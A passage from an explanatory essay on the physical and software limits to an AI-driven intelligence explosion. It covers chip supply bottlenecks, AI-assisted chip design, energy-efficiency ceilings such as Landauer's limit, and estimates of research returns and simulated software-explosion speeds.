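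Packaging and memory had no such reserve. The same four designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and the leading kind of advanced packaging in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so there were almost no other buyers to outbid. In July 2026, Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and he welcomed competition from a rival's packaging technology.

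The main bottleneck also changes from month to month. In January, according to StatementDog's summary of TSMC's fourth-quarter 2025 call, TSMC's wafer supply was the main limit on AI, and power was a smaller problem because the big cloud companies had planned for it five or six years earlier. In November, the International Energy Agency listed delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment as bottlenecks. An AI that removed one of these bottlenecks would speed up production only until another one limited it.

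Power and buildings also make expansion expensive. One of the largest AI data centres, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion. Epoch AI estimates that it has 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 AI chip commonly used as a unit of measure. Epoch AI also estimates that the four designers spent about $53 billion in 2025 on the components of all their AI chips, not counting networks, cooling, buildings and power.

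The agency's forecast is hard to reconcile with several more years of growth at the current pace. The agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025, with AI facilities responsible for three-quarters of the increase. The average power draw of AI facilities would therefore rise by a little over 40 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* found that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the buildings. Adding the forecast 40 gigawatts would be little more than two doublings in five years. Power would double six times in that period if it grew as fast as the power of the largest single data centre has. Either the forecast is far too low, or the growth in power for AI will slow sharply before 2030.

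Local opposition will also delay some projects. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes in the United States, counted $64 billion of projects blocked or delayed by early 2025, including $18 billion blocked. Developers can often move a blocked project elsewhere, so the main effect on AI companies may be delay.

### What AI already does in chip design

AI has helped design commercial chips for several years. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip treats chip layout as a game in which it places blocks of circuitry one at a time. Its score depends on measures such as the length of the wiring between the blocks. Google reported in 2021 that the system could produce a layout in under six hours that was at least as good as one that took engineers months.

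Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of TPUs. It placed 10 blocks in the TPU v5e with 3.2% less wiring than human experts had needed, and 25 blocks in the later Trillium chip with 6.2% less. Shorter wires can save power and time, but cutting wire length by 6% does not improve the whole chip by 6%.

Other researchers have disputed how much AlphaChip adds to existing design software. A group at the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2023 that older optimisation methods and commercial software often did as well or better. Google replied that the group had not first trained the system on earlier chip layouts and had given it too little computing power.

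AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to code, tests them and builds on the best ones. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices, and Google included the simplified circuit in a future TPU after engineers checked it. AlphaEvolve also made a key part of the software that trains Gemini, Google's AI model, 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

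AlphaEvolve also found a better way of assigning jobs to computers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The percentage may be small, but Google did not have to wait for a fab to make new chips, as it would with a new circuit. New software can run on every existing chip within days.

Faster computing has also shortened the preparation of masks. Nvidia said in 2023 that its cuLitho software, which runs the calculations on graphics chips, could cut a two-week job to one night, saving 13 days in a process that takes years.

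These systems work on layouts, circuits, code and calculations, but they do not pour concrete, install lithography machines or connect a data centre to the grid. Fabs also use machine learning to find defects and adjust equipment, which increases the number of working chips, but a wafer still spends months in the factory.

### Can AI build the factories faster?

Forethought argues that none of these limits is permanent. AI companies' profits could pay for more fabs, and AI-controlled robots could eventually build and run them. Forethought's essay on the three kinds of intelligence explosion reasons that if robots can make everything a chip factory needs, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much. If the robots also improved, doubling their number would more than double output, so growth would accelerate. Scarce raw materials could reduce these gains, but Forethought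 notes that innovation has historically more than made up for such shortages.

A later Forethought essay, *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), describes three stages. At first, AI would direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with current physical technology the robots and factories together might be able to copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living cells do.

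The first two stages deserve more weight than the last, which depends on technology that nobody has built. In Forethought's scenario, the industrial base would double every year. That is slower than the current growth of AI computing, which doubles every nine months, but AI can grow this fast today because it takes chips, electricity and money from a much larger economy. If the industrial base were also doubling every year, growth would not have to stop when AI had used up what it could take from other industries.

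An example shows why physical speed matters so much. Suppose a new process takes six years, the middle of TSMC's range, and its stages run one after another. Thinking takes 24 months, trial production 12, building the fab 24 and reaching full output 12.

| | Thought | Physical stages | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 24 months | 48 months | 72 months | 1× |
| Thought 10 times as fast | 2.4 months | 48 months | 50 months | 1.4× |
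| Thought takes no time | 0 | 48 months | 48 months | 1.5× |
| Physical stages twice as fast | 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 1.5× |
| Thought 10 times and physical stages twice as fast | 2.4 months | 24 months | 26 months | 2.7× |

If AI makes design ten times as fast and leaves construction unchanged, the new chips arrive less than two years sooner. Halving the time for the physical stages would save as much time as eliminating the design stage. Companies often start building a fab before they have finished developing the process, so faster design would save even less time than the table suggests.

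Faster design helps more when a chip can be made in an existing fab. If design takes 18 months, and testing, manufacturing and installation take another 12, a tenfold speedup in design reduces the total from 30 months to about 14. Forethought expects anyone who wants fast progress to take shortcuts like this first and to look for ways to build fabs faster.

Faster thinking could also make each generation of chips better instead of bringing it out sooner. With ten times as much design work in the same 24 months, engineers might get two generations' worth of improvement from a single new process. The chips would still take six years to arrive, but computing power would grow faster.

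There is some evidence that construction could speed up without new technology. Exyte, a company that builds fabs, reported in 2024 that a fab takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Differences in permitting, working hours and contractors' experience explain much of the gap, and AI could help with planning and paperwork well before robots could replace the builders. Data centres can also grow quickly when the owner is willing to pay. According to Epoch AI, the Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee grew from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to 200,000 in under six months.

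Production of machines such as ASML's is harder to speed up, because the factories that make them also depend on specialised equipment and skilled workers. A robot that could assemble walls and pipes would not necessarily be able to polish an EUV mirror. Forethought's argument holds only if robots can master every step that limits production or replace it with an easier one. If robots built everything except the mirrors, production could grow only as fast as Zeiss's mirror output.

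Forethought takes the delays seriously, and considers it fairly plausible that software and better chip designs can't sustain acceleration without growth in chip production. In that scenario, AI progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates until AI capabilities double within months or less. Forethought estimates a probability of about 90% that the three loops of software, chip design and chip production would together sustain acceleration, leaving aside regulation and conflict.

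Those obstacles would matter more for factories than for software, since a government can see a fab and refuse it a permit. Forethought therefore expects an explosion that depends on factories to favour countries with a strong industrial base and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states. It expects that a software explosion would most likely begin in the United States, where companies could start with the chips they already had.

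## How much better chips can physically become

Even if AI designed the chips and robots built the fabs, physics would limit how good the chips could get. Heat has been the main obstacle for about twenty years. A chip turns almost all its electricity into heat, and cooling can remove only so much, so the amount of computing a chip can do depends on how much energy each operation takes.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

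Shrinking transistors used to be enough to keep heat under control. The engineer Robert Dennard described the method in 1974, and *Trends in Processor Architecture* (González, 2018) gives the figures. With each generation, chipmakers would shrink transistors by 30% in each dimension and lower the supply voltage by 30%. Twice as many transistors would then fit on a chip, and each could switch 43% faster.

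The energy needed to switch a transistor is roughly *C* × *V*², where *V* is the voltage and *C* is the capacitance, the charge the transistor stores per volt. Both fall by 30%, so the energy falls to about 34% of its previous value. The power of the whole chip stays the same:

2 (transistors) × 1.43 (speed) × 0.34 (energy per switch) ≈ 1

This is Dennard scaling. While it roughly held, clock speeds rose rapidly. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) puts the increase at 200-fold between Intel's 386 processor of 1986 and its Pentium 4 of 2003.

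Voltage fell by only about 15% per generation, less than Dennard's recipe required, because lowering it increases leakage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. To run at a lower voltage, it must turn on more easily, and at room temperature each 60-millivolt reduction in its threshold voltage can multiply the leakage by up to ten. With voltage falling this slowly, power would rise by about 45% per generation if everything else followed the recipe. By the early 1990s, processors already gave off more heat per unit of area than the coil of a hot plate.

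*Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) dates the breakdown of Dennard scaling to around 2006, when clock speeds stalled at about 4 gigahertz. Nvidia's latest AI chip, Rubin, runs at only 2.38 gigahertz (Chu, Patel and Nishball, *Vera Rubin*, 2026).

Transistors kept shrinking, so designers used the extra ones to put several processor cores on each chip. Extra cores help only when a program can split its work into independent parts. The yearly improvement in general-purpose processors fell from 52% to about 22%.

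AI chips take this approach much further. Neural networks mostly multiply large matrices, which thousands of simple arithmetic units can do in parallel while sharing control circuitry. This sharing reduces the energy used for control, but the chip is good at fewer kinds of work.

Shorter numbers have helped even more. According to the US National Academies, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally attributes the past decade's large gains in AI chips to representing numbers with 4 bits instead of 32, rather than to smaller transistors. The circuitry for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit multiplier needs about a sixty-fourth as much as a 32-bit one. Designers can't repeat that saving, because going from 4 bits to 1 would reduce the circuitry only 16-fold and leave each number with just two possible values.

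### The cost of moving data

A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule, a femtojoule (fJ) is a thousandth of that, and an attojoule (aJ) is a thousandth of a femtojoule. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* that one of today's best transistors needs 30–50 aJ to switch.

Sending a signal along a wire takes far more energy than switching a transistor. Charging a wire also takes *C* × *V*², and its capacitance is about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre. At 0.7 volts, each millimetre therefore takes about 100 fJ, as much as switching two or three thousand transistors. Making a wire thinner hardly reduces its capacitance. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) found from industry roadmaps that capacitance per millimetre stayed about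 the same from 2007 to 2022.

Fetching data from separate memory chips takes even more energy. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) gives a figure of 3.44 pJ per bit for a recent type of high-bandwidth memory, or about 55 pJ for a 16-bit number. Nvidia's H100 uses only about 1 pJ for a 16-bit arithmetic operation when running efficiently.

The chip can spread the energy of a fetch over many operations by reusing the number it fetched. When it answers a single user, it may use each of the model's parameters for only one multiplication and one addition per fetch, so the fetch adds about 28 pJ to each operation. If it serves 100 users at once, it can use each fetched parameter in 200 operations, and the added energy falls to about 0.3 pJ per operation. Adiletta and colleagues found that an H100 uses 10 to 1,000 times as much energy per operation when it reuses little data.

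A better layout can therefore save energy without better transistors. Cerebras builds an AI chip out of a whole silicon wafer, so data can travel long distances without leaving the chip. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) found that moving a byte within this wafer took up to 74,000 times less energy than sending it between H100s. But on-chip memory takes up a lot of space, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs four of these wafers.

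### The room left in current transistor technology

Ho and colleagues, working at Epoch AI, estimated how efficient the best possible chip could be with today's basic technology, known as CMOS. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = *N* × *Q* + *N* × *c* × *L* × *V*²

Here *N* is the number of transistors that switch during one operation, and each transistor charges one wire. *Q* is the energy per switch, *c* is the capacitance of a wire per unit length, *L* is the average wire length and *V* is the voltage.

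| | Today | Range assumed at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (*Q*) | 30–50 aJ | 0.03–1 aJ |
| Wire capacitance per millimetre (*c*) | 0.2 picofarads | 0.02–0.2 picofarads |
| Average wire length (*L*) | about 240 nanometres | 12.5–190 nanometres |
| Voltage (*V*) | about 0.7 volts | 0.1–0.6 volts |

The estimate of *N* starts from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. The circuit needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch each time, so the minimum *N* is 30. Control circuitry could raise *N* to 3,000.

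With every quantity at the geometric midpoint of its range, switching takes 52 aJ and wiring 55 aJ. Better transistors alone could therefore save only about half the energy. Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, which they convert to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² sixteen-bit operations per joule, so efficiency could still improve 207-fold. This estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, and Ho and colleagues summarise it as 50- to 1,000-fold.

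The room for improvement has not shrunk much since. Nvidia lists Rubin at 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 4 bits and 4 × 10¹⁵ at 16 bits, and Chu and colleagues report that it draws 1,800–2,300 watts. By the same model, Rubin's energy efficiency could improve by another 240- to 310-fold at 4 bits and 130- to 170-fold at 16 bits. At 16 bits, Rubin is only about 25–60% more efficient than the H100, which came out in 2022.

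Operations per joule do not measure every improvement. Nvidia projects that a rack of Rubin chips can produce up to ten times as much text per megawatt as the previous generation on one demanding task, partly because of faster memory and connections.

More recent estimates of the limit are hard to compare. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the floor for CMOS at around 100 fJ per operation. Rubin already uses only 50–65 fJ for a 4-bit operation at full speed, but it uses 450–575 fJ for a 16-bit one, so a 100 fJ floor for 16-bit operations would leave room for only about a fivefold improvement. Mamaluy and colleagues put the minimum for a reliable switch at about 0.4 aJ, roughly a hundredth of what a switch uses today, which is much closer to Epoch AI's estimate.

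The 200-fold figure is also optimistic about moving data. At the favourable end of their estimates, Ho and colleagues count mainly the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, not the longer ones to memory. The industry also has no plan to reach a 200-fold improvement soon. The 2022 roadmap they cite expected the spacing between transistor gates to shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

### Landauer's limit

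A more fundamental limit applies to any computer that erases information, whatever it is made of. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit must release at least this much energy as heat:

*E* = *k* × *T* × ln 2

*T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin (27°C), the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.0029 aJ. One joule could therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

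To compare this with a chip, we need to know how many bits an operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten for an 8-bit operation, which takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one. The limit would then be about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Rubin performs a little under 10¹³ per joule, so it is about four million times less efficient than Landauer's limit allows.

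Ordinary chips could not close most of that gap. At Landauer's minimum, heat would constantly flip bits at random. In a simple model, the chance of an error is e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy that holds the bit in place. If all 336 billion of Rubin's transistors switched on every clock cycle, an energy of 40 *kT* would still allow more than 3,000 errors a second. Engineers therefore aim for about 100 *kT*, or 144 times Landauer's minimum. Multiplying two numbers also takes hundreds or thousands of switching events instead of ten erasures, and sending the results along wires uses more energy.

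*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls such limits "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". Forethought estimates that better chip technology could raise effective compute a millionfold, assuming engineers get close to Landauer's limit. For gains within the current technology, Forethought uses Epoch AI's figure of about 200-fold.

### How long the room would last

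Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled about every two years. The table shows how long each amount of room for improvement would last at that pace and at ten times that pace.

| Room for improvement | Doublings | At the historical pace | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 5.6 | 11 years | 1.1 years |
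| 200-fold | 7.6 | 15 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 20 years | 2 years |
| 4-million-fold (Landauer's limit) | 22 | 44 years | 4.4 years |

These times are probably too short, because the last improvements before a limit tend to be the hardest. The faster pace would also require a doubling every ten weeks, which is less than the three to five months a batch of wafers now spends in the fab.

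That delay limits how fast chips can improve, whereas the physical limits above set a ceiling on how good they can get. Progress must end at the ceiling, but large and rapid gains can come first. In the earlier example, thinking makes up half of chip research, and each doubling takes 81% as long as the last, starting from two years. With room for eight doublings, slightly more than Epoch AI's middle estimate, progress stops after 8.6 years, and the last doubling takes five and a half months. With room for 22, progress stops after 10.4 years, and the last doubling takes nine days. Forethought argues more generally that a higher ceiling leaves more time to accelerate, so progress reaches a higher top speed.

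Factories could not deliver a new generation of chips every nine days, and that limit on speed would take effect long before chips reached Landauer's limit.

A limit on chips' energy efficiency does not limit the total amount of computing, because people can use more energy. Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at their estimated efficiency limit, running for a year on as much energy as the world used in 2021, could do about ten billion times the computing used to train GPT-4.

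### Raising the ceiling

New kinds of computer could go beyond the limits of CMOS, as the human brain suggests. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that it is roughly 30 to 3,000 times as energy-efficient as current AI hardware. But that comparison depends on how one counts the brain's operations, and nobody knows how to manufacture anything similar.

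Some energy savings require only running circuits more slowly. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) reports that transistors running at very low voltage may use a hundredth of the energy. But chips cost much more than the electricity they use. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If H100s ran at a tenth of their speed, doing the work of one at full speed would take ten, which would cost about $300,000 and save less than $3,000 in electricity.

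Reversible computing would avoid Landauer's limit by not erasing information. Its circuits would charge wires and transistors gradually, then recover most of the energy instead of losing it as heat. Charging a wire ten times more slowly wastes roughly a tenth as much energy, so these machines also trade speed for efficiency. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) treats this as a serious option because conventional chips are approaching practical limits. Ho and colleagues leave it out of their estimate because designers would have to rework the circuits substantially to keep signals synchronized.

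Analogue computing represents numbers as amounts of charge instead of strings of bits. In one design that Mamaluy and colleagues discuss, a few transfers of charge replace the thousands of switches in a digital multiplication. The results are less exact, but neural networks tolerate small errors. Such a circuit needs transistors whose output varies smoothly with their input, but chipmakers have spent six decades perfecting transistors that are either on or off. Researchers don't yet know what the ideal transistor would be for many of these designs.

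AI could speed up the thinking involved in finding out how much better chips can become. Mamaluy and colleagues propose simulating new transistors from basic physics, training fast approximations on the results and using these to search for the best design. Simulations could eliminate many poor designs before anyone makes a test wafer. Engineers would still have to manufacture the new transistor by the billion with few defects, connect it to memory and write software for it. It would also have to outperform conventional chips, which would have improved in the meantime.

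Official targets require faster progress than in the past. A US Department of Energy roadmap calls for microelectronics to become 100 times as energy-efficient in ten years and 1,000 times in twenty. The ten-year target requires a doubling every 18 months. The twenty-year target is at the top of Epoch AI's range for CMOS, so meeting it would probably require a new kind of device. Chipmakers' schedules for new devices are long. Wccftech reports that the Belgian research centre imec does not expect transistors made from atomically thin materials to reach its most advanced planned generation until 2046.

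## Whether better software alone could sustain the acceleration

Fabs, wafers and heat limit how fast and how far chips can improve, but better algorithms can make AI more capable on existing chips. This is the main reply to the view that AI will improve only as fast as semiconductors have, and it is why most arguments for a sudden intelligence explosion are about software.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips and each AI researcher needs ten to run, so it has 1,000 AI researchers. One of them finds an algorithm that lets each researcher do the same work with five chips. The laboratory can now run 2,000 AI researchers, or keep 1,000 and use the other 5,000 chips for experiments.

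The AI workforce could be large from the start, because training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second. But each copy may do less work than a human researcher. If AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's thought, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

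Most measurements of algorithmic efficiency concern the computing needed to train a model, not to run it. Training and running efficiency have improved at similar rates in at least one field, image recognition. OpenAI found that image-recognition programs needed 44 times less computing to train in 2019 than in 2012, which means training efficiency doubled about every 16 months. They needed 18 times less computing to run in 2017 than in 2012, a doubling about every 15 months.

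### Estimating *r* for software

For software, as for chips, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, if both are steady. For example, the efficiency of training image-recognition programs doubled about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of people publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months. Dividing 13 by 9 gives an *r* of about 1.4, which is above the threshold of 1.

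Erdil and colleagues calculated this ratio for five kinds of software. They also fitted a fuller statistical model that allows for randomness in the pace of progress.

| Software | Period | Growth in efficiency | *r*, simple ratio | *r*, fuller model | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | doubles every 9 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | doubles every 11 months | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
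| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | doubles every 2 years | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | doubles every 6.3 years | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Stockfish (chess) | 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 2.4 | 0.8 | about 0.6–1.1 |

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and it is more efficient if it needs less practice. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best solution to problems such as scheduling deliveries with a limited number of trucks.

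Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and the efficiency estimate behind it is weak. Erdil and colleagues took the estimate from a paper whose abstract states that algorithms contributed at least as much to progress as hardware did. They then assumed that hardware had followed Moore's law, so the two-year doubling time reflects how fast chips improved.

The other ranges include 1 partly because there is so little data. For every field except chess, Erdil and colleagues had only a single average growth rate for the whole period. They started from a deliberately vague assumption about *r*, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from about 0.03 to 37, and one data point could only partly narrow that range. Efficiency and effort have also grown at fairly similar rates, so a modest error in either can move the estimate of *r* across the threshold of 1. Such errors are likely because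 the researchers measured effort by counting authors who had published papers on the subject, which leaves out the growing supply of computing for experiments.

Stockfish has much better data, including 255 measurements of its strength and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. The simple ratio, which uses only average growth rates, puts *r* at 2.4, far above the threshold, but the fuller model puts it at 0.8. The ratio is reliable only if progress is steady, and Stockfish improved in jumps, the largest in 2020, when its developers added a neural network.

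For language models, researchers mostly have averages. In a November 2025 essay in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* collection, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured research effort in two ways. When they counted published papers, their central estimate of *r* was above 1 and somewhat higher than for image recognition, but the range was very wide. Their second measure used OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025, when its computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With two-thirds of the weight on computing, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, *r* was about 0.96.

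Neither measure is clearly better, because the count of papers leaves out most of the work done inside AI companies and OpenAI's figures leave out everything it learned from outsiders. Research outside the leading companies probably grew more slowly, so including it in OpenAI's figures would raise *r*.

A software explosion would also have to happen with little growth in experimental compute. If researchers account for only a third of research effort, the condition used for chips requires *r* to exceed 3. None of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is that high.

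### Three times a year or ten

The growth rate assumed for algorithmic efficiency matters as much as the measure of effort. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had fallen by about two-thirds each year. That estimate covers only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

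More recent estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, lists central estimates of between 3-fold and 20-fold a year. Its author, Ho, gives a best guess of 10-fold once later stages of training are included, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold, but acknowledges that his guess could change from day to day.

Cunningham and colleagues calibrate their model with the threefold estimate and assume that research effort also triples each year, which makes *r* exactly 1. The table keeps their assumption about effort and varies only the growth in efficiency. The last column uses the simplest model, in which AI labour is the only input to research.

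| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 150% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 100% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 92% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 76% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 70% |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 61% |

Replacing the threefold estimate with the tenfold one roughly doubles *r* and turns steady growth into a clear acceleration. But the tenfold estimate includes gains from better training data. AI companies spend billions of dollars on that data, and a count of researchers and chips leaves this spending out, so the tenfold estimate probably needs a larger figure for effort too. If research effort grew fivefold a year, tenfold growth in efficiency would give an *r* of 1.4.

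The growth rates come from few data points. A common method is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it and measure how quickly the training computing they needed fell. GPT-5 came out about a month after the rival model Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training computing. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year. Researchers can discard such an implausible result, but the same noise affects results that look reasonable.

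Epoch AI also doubts the faster rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, but they came out almost six years apart, so tenfold growth in efficiency each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2.

Better data could explain part of the gap. In a method called distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the computing. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency excludes the computing used to train the larger model, and a laboratory at the frontier has no larger model to copy.

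### Algorithms that need ever more computing

Another possible explanation is more damaging to the case for a software explosion. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual improvements behind an estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an older kind. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested raised the total to about 76 times, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

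Varying the size of the models revealed most of the missing gain. From 2017, transformers, the design behind today's language models, replaced LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. At a low level of performance, a transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than an LSTM, and at the highest level compared, 29 times less. Extending the trend gives a gain of about 77-fold at the training budgets of 2017 and more than 350-fold at those of 2023.

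The transformer's advantage therefore grew after 2017 even without further improvements to the design, because companies used it with more computing. The 2023 total has three parts:

352 (switch to transformers) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

Gundlach and colleagues put the unrounded total at 3,360. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in doublings. The second came from Chinchilla scaling, named after the model used to demonstrate in 2022 that developers should increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. Earlier advice had put too much of the extra computing into size, and the resulting inefficiency grew with training budgets.

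A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would stop making the gains that come from growing budgets. Gundlach and colleagues also show how much the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers that use a technique called mixture of experts becomes 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs. The same series is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so it shows no progress when measured against them.

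The result depends on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and the estimates for 2023 extend the trend for LSTMs by about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the trend's slope would change the estimates a lot, and LSTMs might have scaled better if researchers had spent years tuning them, as they have with transformers. Epoch AI adds that AI improved in 2025 without much growth in training computing, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

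Image recognition offers some independent evidence that scale matters. OpenAI's 44-fold gain measures the fall in computing needed to match one old program, AlexNet, so it leaves out improvements that work only in much larger models. By that measure, efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every 9. With the same growth in research effort, *r* falls from 1.4 to about 0.8. That estimate is probably too low, since a laboratory with a large but fixed supply of chips could use many improvements that don't help a program as small as AlexNet.

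### What fixed computing would do to research

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how the usual method can mislead. Researchers normally assume that an AI's capability *C* is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training computing *T*, and calculate efficiency as *C*/*T*. Suppose that the true relationship is instead

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where min(*A*, *T*) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms then help only as long as there is enough computing to make use of them.

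| Quality of algorithms (*A*) | Training computing (*T*) | Capability (*C*) | Measured efficiency (*C*/*T*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Doubling the quality of the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory also has ten times as much computing. Measured efficiency then jumps tenfold without any new invention. If AI researchers with fixed computing made the algorithms another thousand times better, capability would not change.

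Cunningham and colleagues leave open the possibility of a software explosion. They suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because computing power was growing so fast. A company that expected to have ten times as many chips within two years had little reason to look for ways to get more out of the chips it had. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would look for different algorithms, as university laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change.

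The reply is plausible, but no leading company is known to have spent years trying to improve AI with a fixed amount of computing power, so nobody knows how many such algorithms exist. Epoch AI suspects that they are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found more of them already, though this argument is weaker if few people had a reason to look.

Forethought had allowed for this problem before Gundlach and colleagues published their results. It first estimated *r* for software at about 1 to 4, higher than the figures for image recognition because it included gains from new abilities and from improvements after pretraining. It then lowered the estimate to 0.5 to 2 for a laboratory with fixed hardware, partly because researchers may have been making the easiest discoveries at each new scale.

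Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues for a smaller correction in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). He accepts that scale-dependent algorithms make an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small because of how AI companies probably measure their progress. If a company compares its newest algorithms with those of a few months earlier, computing power has had little time to grow in between.

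Davidson illustrates scale dependence with an invented example, in which an improvement makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times as large. If training budgets grow about fourfold a year, as they have recently, that advantage grows by only about 4% in three months. Algorithmic efficiency as a whole would grow by 32% over the same period if it triples each year.

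The argument depends on a guess about companies' private methods. It is also a weak defense of the public estimates, many of which compare models made years apart. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

### Simulating a software explosion

An *r* above 1 means that progress accelerates, but it does not tell us how much AI would improve before it stopped. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates what happens after a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Thinking increases 900-fold, while the number of chips stays fixed. Three inputs largely determine the result:

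- The initial speedup. Software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research. *r* starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This figure already includes a reduction for the fixed supply of experimental compute, so the threshold is still 1.
- The distance to the limits of software. Efficiency can improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude, or between a millionfold and ten-quadrillionfold.

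The simulation assumes that software efficiency had recently been doubling every three months. With the median speedup, the first doubling takes 11 days. The value of *r* then falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with random values from these ranges. The percentages show how often AI made at least the stated amount of progress, measured in years at the recent pace.

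| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

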